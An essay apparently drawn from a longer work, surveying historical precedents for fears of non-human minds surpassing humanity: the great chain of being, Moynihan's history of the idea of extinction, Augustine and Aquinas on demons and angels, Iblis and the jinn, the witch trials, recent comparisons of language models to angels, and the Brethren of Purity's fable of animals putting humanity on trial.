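# Historical precedents for fears of non-human minds surpassing humanity

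## What counts as a precedent, and what the evidence can show

For more than two thousand years people have described, and sometimes feared, minds greater than their own in gods and spirits, in animals, in machines and on other planets. Many people now fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will displace humanity, and scholars disagree about whether that fear is old or new. Most of the minds that people feared in the past never appeared. That is a reason to give the current fear less weight, but a weak one if it differs from the earlier fears in an important way.

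One difficulty is that people use "being surpassed" to cover at least four different fears. The first is the fear of harm from a stronger being, such as a bear, which need not be very intelligent to frighten a traveller. The second is the fear of being outthought by something that understands what we cannot and might see through us or deceive us. The third is the fear of losing our place, whether that is paid work, rule over the Earth or the special status of being the only creature that reasons. Something without a mind can cause this kind of loss too, as the power loom did when it took work from weavers. The fourth is the fear of human extinction, which a large comet could also cause.

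In its fullest form, the fear of AI is that machines will outthink people, that people will hand over their work and then their decisions, and that in the end they will be unable to stop the machines from harming or destroying them. An older text may contain only one part of this sequence, so the parts need separate terms. Surpassing means exceeding humans in intellect, in one domain or in general. Displacement means the loss of a position that humans held. Losing a job, a throne and a life are so different that the word is of little use without saying which is meant. A precedent is an earlier fear or episode that shares with the fear of AI at least the idea of a non-human mind greater than ours. This definition is deliberately broad. It excludes the loom and the comet but includes angels, whether or not anyone ever expected an angel to take their place.

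### The great chain of being

Through most of European history, educated people believed that the universe contained beings cleverer than humans. They pictured a great chain of being, a ranking that ran from bare matter through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God. The historian Arthur Lovejoy, in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), identified three principles in it: the universe contains every kind of being that could exist (plenitude), each kind differs from the next by the least possible degree (continuity), and all the kinds form one hierarchy (gradation). By Lovejoy's account, most philosophers and men of science accepted this picture without question from late antiquity to the end of the eighteenth century. Its ingredients came from Plato and Aristotle, but the Neoplatonists, followers of the third-century philosopher Plotinus, first organised them fully, according to Lovejoy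 (quoted in the Kuyper Foundation's *The Great Chain of Verbiage*, 2019).

Humans stood in the middle of the scheme, below whole orders of angels, which the theologian Thomas Aquinas held to be intellects without bodies. Nothing in it gave humans reason to expect that angels would replace them, as some people now fear AI will, because the ranks were fixed. Angels had no use for the human place, since they already had a better one, and plenitude required humans to keep filling their own.

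Alexander Pope put the point in verse in the 1730s. In *Essay on Man*, Epistle I, he warned that with "one step broken, the great scale's destroy'd". Pope does imagine humans being displaced from their rank, but by the creatures below them rather than the beings above. If humans pressed upon the higher powers, the lower creatures might press upon humans. The trouble begins with the human wish to rise, which the Open Book Publishers commentary *An Essay on Man* traces to pride or presumption.

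The chain also left no way for a lesser mind to produce a greater one, as a person would by building a machine cleverer than themselves. Nearly all ancient and medieval thinkers outside the Epicurean school took it as obvious that perfect things come before imperfect ones, and so that greater minds existed before lesser ones.

The great chain of being did not protect human dignity. Lovejoy argued in *Essays in the History of Ideas* that eighteenth-century writers took the chain's continuity to mean that no gap could separate humans from the other animals. In their view, humans differed from the highest animals by an almost imperceptible degree, and no link was more essential than another or existed merely for another's sake. A believer in the chain could therefore accept that humans had lost much of their status while still thinking their place in it was secure.

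The position changed with the idea that the ranks followed one another in time. The historian Thomas Moynihan tells part of this story in Big Think's *The philosophers who predicted “ultimate” forms of consciousness*. The American geologist James Dwight Dana noticed that several lineages of crustaceans had concentrated their nervous systems towards the head. In 1852 he named this tendency cephalization, and he came to treat it as a general law of life. By 1885 the German philosopher Carl du Prel was arguing that the senses had multiplied from the oyster to man, so there was no reason to think the process had finished. The novelist Samuel Butler had already asked in 1872 whether people were creating their own successors in machines.

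Once people thought a higher rank of beings could arrive after humans, it could also replace them, and the fear of being outthought became clearly connected for the first time with the fear of losing one's place. Biologists have since given up the belief that evolution has a particular direction, which removes the argument that greater minds must come after us but leaves open whether they could.

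### Apocalypse and extinction

The fear of ceasing to exist may have a much shorter history than the other three. Moynihan argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), adapted from his book *X-Risk*, that the idea of human extinction did not and could not exist until a few centuries ago. He uses "extinction" to mean that humans disappear for good, along with everything they find meaningful, and the physical universe carries on without purpose. Myths and scriptures are full of endings of the world, but something of value survives them, in an afterlife, the gods or a new creation. These catastrophes also have a moral lesson and complete the moral order, whereas extinction leaves no one for whom such an order could exist.

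Moynihan's main explanation is that people assumed value to be indestructible. Plato described cataclysms wiping out earlier humanities in an eternal cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but also held that time makes good every loss. When astronomers later accepted that whole planets could perish, the idea of plenitude preserved the assumption, because a universe full of inhabited worlds could spare one. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of his case by the podcast Hear This Idea, notes that Immanuel Kant said he was ready to bet all his earthly goods that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited.

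Moynihan divides the history into four phases.

| Period | Moynihan's name for it | The prevailing belief | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistory to 1600 | Indestructible value | Nature eventually restores whatever it loses | Plato's recurring cataclysms |
| 1600 to 1800 | Cosmic nonchalance | Worlds can perish, but humans live elsewhere or will re-emerge | Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley propose prehistoric extinctions in the 1680s, and few follow them |
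| 1800 to 1950 | Cosmic loneliness | Extinction is possible and final, but remote | Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) |
| About 1950 to the present | Astronomical value | Extinction is a practical danger and a matter for policy | Nuclear weapons |

The change between the second and third phases came from several sciences at once. Fossils were the hardest evidence to explain away. The naturalist John Ray saw that some matched no known species, and he supposed that the creatures must still be living in unexplored parts of the world. This became less plausible as explorers mapped more of the world, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Meanwhile, the mathematics of probability let people reason about events that had never happened. Thomas Bayes's work appeared in 1763, and ten years later Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood that a comet would strike the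 Earth. In the 1770s the Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would vanish irreversibly with it. Moynihan considers Shelley's novel the first proper depiction of a catastrophe after which the rest of nature continues.

The claim that people *could not* think of extinction looks too strong, even on his own evidence. His timeline includes theologians such as William of Ockham, who in the fourteenth century conducted thought experiments about a possible world without human minds, while believing that God would never make such a world real. They could imagine extinction but had no reason to expect it. This weaker thesis seems well supported, at least for the learned Europeans who wrote most of his sources.

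Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) begins the history of the idea earlier than Moynihan does, with the Presocratics, the Greek philosophers before Socrates. The two may differ partly because they define extinction differently. The idea is ancient if extinction means every human dying, even where humans later return, but Moynihan's dates become much more plausible if only a permanent loss counts.

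In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's *X-Risk*, Tyler Harper (2021) objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, although British eugenicists of the early twentieth century were preoccupied with the end of the species. He also disagrees with Moynihan about Charles Darwin's influence. In Moynihan's timeline, *On the Origin of Species* (1859) encouraged confidence in progress, so fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction. Harper thinks no other text of its century did more to change how the English-speaking world thought about extinction, because Darwin presented it as an ordinary, gradual process that people might foresee and plan against.

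The two accounts are more similar than they look, since degeneration was what the eugenicists were trying to prevent. But Harper's examples show a risk in collecting precedents, because a fear that humanity will lose its place can turn out to be one class's fear of another. When the physician Charles John Bond compared the poor to parasitic cancer cells in 1928, he was talking about the survival of the race, but he feared the poor having children.

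Moynihan has been working on a book closer to the comparison with AI, *Ants, Aliens, & A.I.: Nonhuman Intelligence and Human Extinction*, which the Berggruen Institute's biographical page *Thomas Moynihan* lists as under contract with MIT Press. It does not seem to have been published as of December 2026, and Big Think's biography, also titled *Thomas Moynihan*, mentions only *X-Risk*.

If even the weaker version of his thesis is right, some fears of AI have much older precedents than others. Stories of beings that outthink us can be as old as writing, but stories in which such beings cause our extinction, in the full sense, should be hard to find before about 1800. A clear earlier example would count against his thesis.

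### The continuity claim and the difference in kind

There are two competing interpretations of the historical record. One, the continuity claim, is that the fear of AI is the latest instance of an old pattern, and that whatever explained the earlier instances explains this one too. The claim depends mostly on that shared explanation, because a patient reader can find resemblances between almost any two fears.

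The claim has at least two versions. One is that people inherited these ideas from religion. Arc's *The deep spiritual history of AI* finds religious structures such as transcendence, immortality and the singularity in the field's core vocabulary, and presents this as a genealogy that can be proved. The other version is that a common cause produces similar ideas independently. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who did fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands between 1915 and 1918, held that magic arises when people feel powerless before a natural world they can neither understand nor control. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) raises the question of whether his theory also fits programmers who feel that their software has a spirit of its own. If it does, opaque machines might lead people to imagine superior minds even if they had not inherited the idea from religion.

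The rival view is that the fear of AI differs in kind from earlier fears because it has a feature they lacked, which changes how one should judge it. Novelty alone is not enough. For example, machines differ from demons in running on electricity, but that hardly affects how one should judge the fear. A better candidate is that engineers are building the minds in question, so people can examine them. Another is that the warnings now come with explicit estimates. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% for annihilation.

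Even if someone does establish a line of descent from religion, it is less clear than it seems what that would prove. Two German philosophers argued over a very similar case. Karl Löwith maintained in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was only the Christian expectation of the end of history in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea with its own grounds, which had taken over a role left vacant because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. If people then expected too much of progress, he argued, it was because Christianity had taught them to.

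In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and partly revises his own book, *X-Risk*. He still separates extinction from apocalypse, but he now thinks that religious expectations can distort how people talk about extinction, and that he may have overreached in this way himself at the end of the book. Medieval theologians distinguished what God does within the order he has chosen from everything that an all-powerful being could do. Moynihan likens this to researchers' distinction between AI systems that are "aligned" with human interests and systems that are not. He insists that none of this shows that AI is safe.

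That seems right, except that a fear's origin does bear on its credibility if the same cause would have produced the fear whether or not the danger was real. A defender of the continuity claim who wants to dismiss the fear of AI has to show that this is true of it, and pointing to similar fears in the past is far from enough.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Texts make up most of the older evidence. A text proves that at least one person had a thought by a certain date, but not that the writer feared what he described, let alone that his neighbours did. For example, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out in 1796 that the small chance of a collision with a comet accumulates over long periods, but Moynihan records that Laplace remained confident civilisation would re-emerge. Satirists and preachers also have reasons other than fear for inventing monsters. The lack of a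 text is even weaker evidence, because few people in most centuries could write and much of what they wrote has been lost.

Episodes such as panics and riots are usually better evidence of fear than writing is, because they show what people did. But people remember these episodes selectively. If a crowd hears frightening news and simply goes home, chroniclers have nothing to record. A less obvious bias is that once a feared thing happens, people list it as an event instead of a fear, so a collection of famous panics will consist mostly of false alarms, however often the alarmed were right. This bias is complete for human extinction, because any historian alive to study the record will find that humanity has always survived, whether the danger was large or small.

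Counting stories and news articles corrects for the habit of picking striking examples, but the counts measure what writers produced and editors printed. Opinion surveys come closer to measuring how widely people hold a fear, but they measure stated worry, which shifts with the wording of the question and may have no consequences for the respondent. Surveys are also too recent to compare thirteenth-century villagers' concern about demons with office workers' concern about AI.

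Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. A psychologist can tell half the participants, chosen at random, that machines now have some trait they thought uniquely human, tell the rest something neutral, and attribute the difference in their answers to the message. The common-cause version of the continuity claim needs this kind of evidence. But the setting is small, often a few minutes in front of a screen, and it takes further argument to show that the same cause affects a whole society over decades.

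Cases in which a more capable rival did arrive can help show whether a fear was correct, but they provide little evidence of how many people shared it. There are few such cases, and most involve a single skill or trade. Anyone using them to estimate the odds for AI must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases considered comparable to AI, and that choice can largely determine the estimate.

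## Religious doctrine on spirits with greater minds than ours

Christian and Muslim theologians assumed that spirits with more powerful minds than ours existed, and some worked out in detail what such spirits could know and do. Ordinary people believed in them too. *Demons in the Theology of Augustine* (Wiebe 2015) quotes the historian Peter Brown, according to whom people in Roman North Africa, where Augustine of Hippo (354–430) grew up, felt the presence of demons about as intensely as people now feel the presence of dangerous bacteria. Augustine was ritually salted as a child to keep demons away.

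### Augustine on how demons know things

A pagan oracle had apparently predicted the fall of the great temple of Serapis in Alexandria, which fell in 391 or 392, and some Christian laymen wanted to know how a false god could have been right. Augustine tried to explain this in *On the Divination of Demons*, written between about 406 and 410.

His answer relies almost entirely on natural causes. He thought demons had bodies of air, which gave them far sharper senses than ours and let them move faster than birds. They also lived much longer than humans and so had more experience. Much of what looks like prophecy, on this account, is a demon seeing something happen far away and reporting it long before a human messenger arrives.

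In Augustine's account, demons also foretell things they are about to do themselves. For example, they can announce a sickness and then cause it by fouling the air. They can predict some human crimes because they arrange them, slipping images into a corrupt person's thoughts while he is awake or asleep, and they know his habits well enough to be sure he will give in. They forecast storms from signs in the air, as a doctor forecasts the course of an illness. They also read minds, in a sense. Strong emotion shows on a person's face, and Augustine supposed that calmer thoughts leave fainter traces in the body, which humans miss and demons can detect.

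O'Neill (2011), in *‘You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive’*, compares these demons to Sherlock Holmes, who astonishes Watson at their first meeting by knowing where he has been, but seems much less uncanny once he explains how he worked it out. On this reading, a demon's knowledge differs from ours in degree rather than in kind. In his later *Retractations*, Augustine still held that demons learn people's thoughts, but admitted that he had been too bold in explaining how. Wiebe argues that by the end of his life Augustine was close to agnostic about whether demons had bodies of air.

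As for the temple, Augustine pointed out that the Hebrew prophets had long foretold the end of the pagan gods. The demons knew the prophecies, but perhaps disbelieved them or kept quiet to avoid losing worshippers. When the end was plainly coming, Serapis announced it so as not to look ignorant.

### Augustine's two replies

Augustine thought that people who worshipped demons for these abilities were mistaken, because greater powers do not make a being more worthy. A hound has a better sense of smell than its master, a vulture can find a carcass from very far away, and an eagle is said to spot fish under the waves from high in the air. Yet nobody thinks these animals are better than people, who use reason to catch and tame them.

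The comparison of demons to hounds works only because the hound surpasses us in smell while, as Augustine says outright, its mind is no wiser than ours. Reason gives humans command over animals, so if a demon could also reason better than we do, the comparison would put us in the hound's position. Another of his comparisons avoids this problem. Upright young men do not think wicked old men better than themselves merely because the old men have learned more, and the same goes for a corrupt doctor or sailor who can predict things his customers cannot. Here the standard is goodness of will, which would still apply to a mind that surpassed us in everything. But this standard settles only whom we should admire, and a patient still has more reason to worry about a wicked doctor if the doctor is also very clever.

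Augustine's other reply, which does concern danger, is that demons can act only as far as God permits. They often get the future wrong because a command from above upsets their plans. He compares them to officials who promise something in good faith and then find that their superiors have forbidden it. When a prediction fails, he says, the demons let their human interpreters take the blame.

This reply offers limited comfort because Augustine believes God permits many evils. Earlier in the same work, the laymen argue that pagan divination must be acceptable or God would have stopped it, and Augustine answers that God also allows murder, adultery and theft, though he punishes them. Augustine therefore promises that demons will not win in the end, but not that they will leave any particular person alone. His reply also offers no comfort to a reader who doubts that anyone stronger is supervising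 the demons.

### Aquinas on the angelic intellect

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas held that angels and demons had no bodies, so he had to attribute their advantage over humans to intellect rather than sharper senses. This makes his account a much clearer example than Augustine's of non-human minds surpassing ours.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas describes human reasoning as discursive, meaning that it moves from one known thing to another. A student who has learned the axioms of geometry still has to prove the theorems one by one, but an angel that understood the axioms would see at once everything that follows from them. Likewise, we learn what a horse is and then gradually judge what is true of horses, whereas an angel that grasps the nature of a horse already knows everything that this nature includes or rules out. Angels can follow a syllogism, but they never need one to discover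 anything. People usually cite reasoning to show their superiority over animals, but Aquinas attributes our need for it to the "feebleness" of our intellectual light.

Aquinas also argues that angels' knowledge has limits. They can think of many things at once by their natural knowledge only when a single concept covers them all. They also cannot see directly into a human mind. In the article *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, he agrees with Augustine that spirits can infer a good deal from the body, and adds that doctors can tell some emotions from the pulse. But what a person is thinking depends on the will, and only God has access to that.

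In *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*, Aquinas argues that demons, who are fallen angels, kept all their natural knowledge when they fell. An angel is a simple intellect, so it has no part that can be removed as punishment, as a judge might have a man's hand cut off. Demons have, however, completely lost the kind of knowledge that produces love of God. They are never mistaken about the natural properties of anything, though they can be wrong about what God will do beyond nature. On seeing a dead man, for example, a demon may conclude that he will not rise again.

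In Aquinas's account, a demon has something like a perfect natural scientist's knowledge but a corrupt will. Aquinas offers no support for the hope that a sufficiently intelligent being would become good through intelligence alone. He thinks demons lack a kind of wisdom that no amount of cleverness about the natural world could supply.

### Iblis and the jinn

In the Qur'an, God makes the jinn, invisible beings with minds and wills of their own, out of fire before he makes Adam out of clay. When God tells the angels that he will place a deputy on earth, they ask why he would choose a creature that will spread corruption and shed blood. God then teaches Adam the names of all things. The angels cannot give the names and admit that they know only what God has taught them. Adam, though created later, thus surpasses the angels in at least one respect.

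In the Qur'an, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and all of them do except Iblis, who says that he is better because he was made from fire and Adam from clay. God casts him out. Iblis asks for a reprieve until the day of resurrection and vows to spend it leading humans astray. The *Life of Adam and Eve*, a Jewish or Christian work that probably predates the Qur'an, has a similar scene in which Satan refuses to honour Adam, who is younger than he is.

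The Persian scholar al-Tabari (died 923) collected earlier interpretations of these passages in his commentary on the Qur'an. In one tradition he reports, the jinn lived on the earth before humans and filled it with bloodshed until an army of angels drove them off to the islands and mountains. The eighteenth sura describes Iblis as one of the jinn, but some commentators held that he was a fallen angel. Al-Tabari also disputes Iblis's argument that being made of fire makes him superior, on the grounds that fire is rash and unsteady while clay is patient and firm.

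In this story of displacement, the older mind loses its rank and the human benefits. People who fear AI expect to be in the position of Iblis, watching a newer creature made of humbler stuff receive the honours. The Qur'an does not treat his resentment sympathetically, since God gave the order to bow.

The jinn of the Qur'an do not know everything. In the thirty-fourth sura, King Solomon dies leaning on his staff, and the jinn keep working for him. They realize he is dead only when a small creature gnaws through the staff and his body falls. Iblis, or Satan, cannot compel anyone. In the fourteenth sura, he tells the damned that he only called them and they answered.

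### The witch trials

Fear of demons had its worst consequences in Europe between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when courts executed people for witchcraft. Historians generally estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 died. Roughly three quarters of them were women.

The legal mechanism was the pact with the devil, an idea much older than the trials. Augustine wrote in *On Christian Doctrine* that omens have force only through a prior understanding with demons, which works like a shared language. He urged Christians to "fear and shun the fellowship of demons". Medieval theologians, including Aquinas, built on this by distinguishing a tacit pact, made just by using superstitious means, from an express pact, made knowingly. On this view, every magician had deserted God and joined God's enemy, because magic worked only through demons, and demons helped only those who had made a pact with them.

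This reasoning let judges punish people for allegiance to evil spirits as well as for harming others. The criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued in 1532 prescribed death by fire for magic that caused harm and left the penalty for harmless magic to the court. In 1572 Electoral Saxony made the pact punishable by burning, whether or not the accused had hurt anyone. An English statute of 1604 made it a capital crime to make a covenant with an evil spirit. Since a secret pact leaves no ordinary evidence, many courts relied on confessions, often obtained under torture. Interrogators then asked who else had attended the witches' gatherings, so one confession could produce a dozen new suspects.

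Johann Weyer, physician to the Duke of Cleves, attacked the witch trials in *De praestigiis daemonum* (1563). He had no doubt that demons existed and were extremely cunning, and he argued that their cunning made their victims less guilty. Most of the accused, he wrote, were old and melancholic women whose imaginations the devil had deceived. Their supposed pact was invalid as a contract because the devil was defrauding them, and the devil could raise storms without their help. The French jurist Jean Bodin replied furiously in 1580. In 1584 the English writer Reginald Scot went further than Weyer and attributed most witchcraft to fraud, delusion and forced confession.

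Alonso de Salazar Frías, a sceptic within the Spanish Inquisition, investigated a witch panic in the Basque country in 1611 and 1612. He examined well over a thousand confessions and found no physical evidence to support them. He concluded that there had been neither witches nor bewitched in the region until people began to talk and write about them.

The witch trials are good evidence that people were afraid enough to kill, but weaker evidence that they feared a superior mind. Villagers usually complained that a neighbour had sickened a child or killed a cow. The charge of a pact with the Devil came mostly from theologians and lawyers, and even they were accusing the witch of treason rather than superior intelligence.

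### Whether people feared being outthought

The theologians, too, worried mainly about harm and corruption. Aquinas wrote in *On the Wickedness of Demons* that demons attack people out of envy, to impede their progress, and that the devil tempts people to make them sin. O'Neill argues that Augustine considered demons a danger to the mind, character and body, disagreeing with the historian G. R. Evans, who held that Augustine reduced demonic power to deception. O'Neill's reading is more convincing, since *On the Divination of Demons* describes demons spreading real disease.

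A demon's superior mind made it more dangerous but did not let it simply overpower a human mind. Wiebe reads Augustine as holding that demons can act on the senses and the imagination but cannot reach the intellect, where a person judges what is good. They therefore have to make something bad look good and wait for the person to consent. The effects could still be alarming. Augustine tells of a man who ate drugged cheese, lay in bed for days without anyone being able to wake him, and dreamed that he was a horse carrying grain to soldiers. Aquinas takes a similar view in *On the Activities of Angels*, arguing that angels and demons can stir up images and passions but the will remains free to resist them.

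In Augustine's reading of the Eden story, a demon speaking through the serpent brought about the fall of both Adam and Eve but outwitted only Eve. Following Saint Paul, Augustine held that Adam was not deceived. Eve believed the promise that they would become like gods, while Adam saw through it and ate anyway because he did not want to be parted from his wife.

Augustine's account of demons contains little fear that they will displace humans. The demons want humans to worship them in God's place, so they need humans to stay where they are. They have no use for human work and no plan to replace humans on earth.

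### Angels and language models

Some philosophers have recently used this doctrine to think about AI, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Jagannathan (2024), in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, describes teaching a university seminar that read Aquinas on angels alongside modern papers on minds and machines. He worried that his doubts about AI were mere prejudice in favour of creatures like us, and angels interested him because a theory of intelligence that covers beings without bodies is hard to accuse of that prejudice.

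Jagannathan finds a superficial likeness between chatbots and angels, since a chatbot produces a finished answer almost at once, as an angel would. Aquinas held that angels do not really speak to humans, because speech requires a living body, and that they only produce sounds resembling it. But in the version that Public Discourse (2024) published, Jagannathan argues that language models lack intellect and will, the two capacities Aquinas thought essential to a mind. He argues that they lack intellect because they rearrange our descriptions of the world without trying to grasp the world itself, just as an echo in a cave is not the speech of rocks, and that they lack will because they have no purposes of their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the gap between angels and computers is impossible to bridge because angels' knowledge is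 intuitive and involves no steps.

*From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (Haselager, 2024) adapts Aquinas's comparison of humans with angels to include AI. Humans, unlike angels, must reason to reach understanding, while AI reasons without ever reaching it. Haselager distinguishes smartness, the ability to solve problems, from understanding what the problems are about, and thinks that AI has made rapid progress in smartness but none in understanding. He illustrates this lack of understanding with a 2020 exchange in which he told the chatbot Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested that he look for them on a hand.

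Current models rarely make the kind of mistake in that example. Haselager expected this improvement. He says the errors matter because they expose a mechanism that works on the form of words without their meaning, and that the mechanism will remain when the errors have gone. But once models stop making the errors, the old ones are weaker evidence that such a mechanism is still at work. His case then depends on showing that no system that learns from the statistics of words could come to understand them, which a collection of failures from 2020 cannot prove.

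Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view in a 2026 article in *Nature*. They were not answering Jagannathan or Haselager, but their argument applies to both. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, with enough breadth and depth, and write that it can exist in very different materials. By that standard, they consider it clear that AI already has human-level intelligence.

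The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser rejects this on grounds close to Jagannathan's. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he objects that their definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose methods cannot produce real magic however convincing the show becomes.

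The magician comparison assumes what Feser needs to prove. We know that a conjuror's methods are not magical, but the dispute is about whether a computer's methods can amount to thought. Chen and his colleagues also have a problem, because they define intelligence by performance and their critics are asking about something else. Performance matters more for the fear of AI. A reader commenting under Feser's post observed that computers able to do any human job, or to invent technologies that wipe out humanity, would have enormous consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent.

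Jagannathan partly concedes this in a follow-up essay of September 2025, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*. He still treats a hostile superintelligence as science fiction, but he is troubled by a similarity between AI and demons. Demons were supposed to feed people's imaginations false images until their choices were only half their own, and he thinks AI and social media now do something similar to people who get most of their picture of the world from screens. If he is right, a machine can weaken human judgement without understanding anything, and his argument that language models have no minds is much less reassuring than it first appears.

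## Arguments that animals outdo humans or could replace them

Augustine cited the hound's sense of smell and the eagle's eyesight to show that such abilities do not raise an animal above a human. Other writers, before and long after him, used similar examples to argue that they do. Most of them wanted to humble their readers, and hardly any before the nineteenth century suggested that an animal might take humanity's place.

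### Plutarch, Rorarius and Montaigne

In Plutarch's dialogue *Gryllus*, written around the year 100, the sorceress Circe has turned some Greeks into animals, and Odysseus wants her to turn them back. She tells him to ask them first. One of them, now a pig named Gryllus, refuses. He argues that beasts fight without trickery, never beg for mercy, have no interest in gold, and mate only in season. He adds that nature has taught them medicine, so that a sick pig knows to look for river crabs. Odysseus objects that creatures with no knowledge of God can hardly have reason. Gryllus answers with a jibe about Odysseus's reputed father, the impious Sisyphus, and the surviving text stops there.

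The papal diplomat Girolamo Rorario, or Rorarius, wrote a Latin treatise in 1544 arguing that animals often use reason better than people do. According to Pierre Bayle, whose dictionary made Rorario famous in 1697, he wrote it because he was annoyed at a learned man who had ranked Charles V below earlier emperors.

Michel de Montaigne had a more serious purpose, which was to break people's confidence in unaided reason and so leave more room for faith. In his "Apology for Raymond Sebond" (1580), he wonders whether his cat is amusing herself with him when he plays with her. He also retells Plutarch's story of a fox that puts its ear to a frozen river, hears water running close below, and decides not to cross. None of the three writers imagined animals ruling people.

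### The Case of the Animals versus Man

The most thorough argument of this kind is *The Case of the Animals versus Man Before the King of the Jinn*, a fable from tenth-century Iraq in which animals take humanity to court. It fills most of the epistle on animals in an encyclopaedia of some fifty epistles by the Brethren of Purity, an anonymous group of philosophers in Basra.

*Odd Conclusion or Peculiar Plot?* (Salim, 2021) summarises the story. A storm drives a ship to an island ruled by Bīwarāsp, a just king of the jinn. The passengers settle there and put the local animals to work, and when some run away, the men hunt them as rebellious slaves. The animals complain to the king that humans abuse them and have no right to call themselves the animals' masters. Seventy men come to court to answer the charges.

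The fable also explains how humans came to dominate. The version Dowson translated in *Ikhwanu-s Safa* (1869) begins with people so few that they hid from wild beasts in caves. As they multiplied, they built towns, set snares, and worked the animals until holes formed in their backs. The mule later tells the court that his kind had lived undisturbed before God made Adam. The story therefore presents humans as newcomers who displaced the animals.

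The first human speaker quotes verses from the Qur'an in which God provides livestock for people to ride and eat. The mule replies that the verses list blessings for which people should be thankful, and that God also made the sun, moon and clouds subject to humans without making them slaves. When the humans boast of their upright posture and mock the shapes of other animals, the mule answers that anyone who insults a creature insults its maker. The ass, ox, camel and others then describe how people treat them.

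The king adjourns until morning. The animals send messengers to six other kinds of creature, from birds of prey to crawling things, asking for advocates, while the humans discuss tactics. *The Animal Fable of the Ikhwān al-Ṣafāʼ in Context* (Mattila, 2019) recounts that some townsmen suggest selling all the livestock in case they lose. A nomad protests that his people would have no milk, meat or clothing. He says it would be better to treat the animals kindly, since they feel and suffer. The humans stand to lose their servants and the title of master, but nobody in the story worries that the animals will rule them.

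Mattila identifies two strategies in the animals' arguments. One is to show that some animal also has a supposedly unique human trait. When a Persian boasts of human arts and crafts, the parrot tells the court that bees build regular hexagons without a compass or a straight-edge. The animals make similar arguments about social organisation and language. The other strategy is to grant that a trait is uniquely human but deny that it is worth having. The animals argue that fine food and clothes cause stress and illness, that philosophy leads only to doubt, and that they need no religious rites because they worship God by nature.

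The humans also argue that they all share one form while animals have many, and that unity should rule over diversity. The nightingale replies that humans have split into sects that attack one another, whereas the animals, whatever their shapes, agree that there is one God. A man from the Hijaz, in western Arabia, then appeals to the immortality of the human soul and the promise of paradise. The nightingale answers that the Qur'an pairs each promise with a threat of punishment, and that the two sides are equal because animals can expect neither.

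The man from the Hijaz finally says that humans have prophets, imams and saints among them, and the animals concede at once. They and the wise jinn agree that the humans have found the truth, and ask to hear more about these holy people. The human advocates, who have talked for days, have nothing to say. Another man then comes forward, who is Persian by breeding, Greek in science and Christian in manners, among many other things. The story ends after he describes the saints.

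### The disputed ending

The verdict has puzzled scholars because, as Salim notes, most people are not saints, and the charge of cruelty is never directly answered. The animals also seem to have already rebutted a very similar claim. Sarra Tlili observes in *We Are All Equal, or Are WE?* that they treat prophets and scriptures as a sign that humans are misguided and need help. She calls the outcome "at once puzzling and disappointing". Salim reports Tlili's conjecture, from a 2014 article, that the Brethren set out to teach zoology and kindness to animals, found they had made the animals' case too strong, and changed the outcome to protect their own doctrine.

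Salim thinks the plot needs more explaining than the verdict, which is what one would expect from the Brethren. They believed that all things flow from God in ranks, with humans at the top of the earthly ones. On Salim's reading, the animals refute every bad reason for human pride and leave only one good reason, that humans can perfect their souls, though most never do. Humans' high rank also makes them more answerable to God for how they treat animals.

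Mattila likewise thinks the Brethren never doubted that humans were superior, and that they used the debate partly as a lively way to teach zoology. But Mattila thinks their concern about cruelty was genuine. In the introduction to the epistle they say they will expose human tyranny over animals, and in another epistle they object to slaughter that causes pain.

Other scholars think the Brethren intended a hidden meaning. Almutawa (2023), in *Narrative in Rasāʾil Ikhwān al-Ṣafāʾ*, reports Godefroid de Callataÿ's argument that they reserved a deeper level of the story for chosen readers. Mattila suggests that the suffering animals may also stand for virtuous believers under tyrants. Loevy (2018), in *The Ikhwan al-Safa's Animal Accusers*, calls for rethinking the standard interpretation of the ending on philosophical and historical grounds.

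Scholars disagree about which argument wins the case. According to the conference abstract *A Tale of Two Endings*, some think it is immortality, some think it is the saints, and others infer a reason that the text does not state. The abstract attributes the confusion partly to an ambiguous ending and partly to differences between manuscripts that translators have failed to convey. Dowson worked from an 1810 Urdu version whose translator, Ikram Ali, had orders to cut the difficult passages. Ikram Ali's preface presents the fable simply as a demonstration of human perfections.

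Salim and Mattila have the better case about what the Brethren intended, because the Brethren state plainly outside the fable how they rank beings. The winning argument in the fable is still not a good one. It gives every human a right over every ox because a few humans are holy, although the Brethren themselves wrote that a vicious human is the worst of all creatures. The humans win only on holiness, since the animals do at least as well whenever the argument is about skill or cleverness.

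The Brethren also gave the ranks an order in time. De Callataÿ (2022), in *The Ikhwān al-Ṣafāʾ on Animals*, explains that in their scheme minerals appeared on earth first, then plants, then animals, each nobler than the one before. Humans came last, as the goal of creation. The Brethren still thought angels knew more than humans, and compared the difference to that between land animals and the less knowing sea animals. But they expected no new earthly creature to come after humans and take over as humans had.

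### Rank after Darwin

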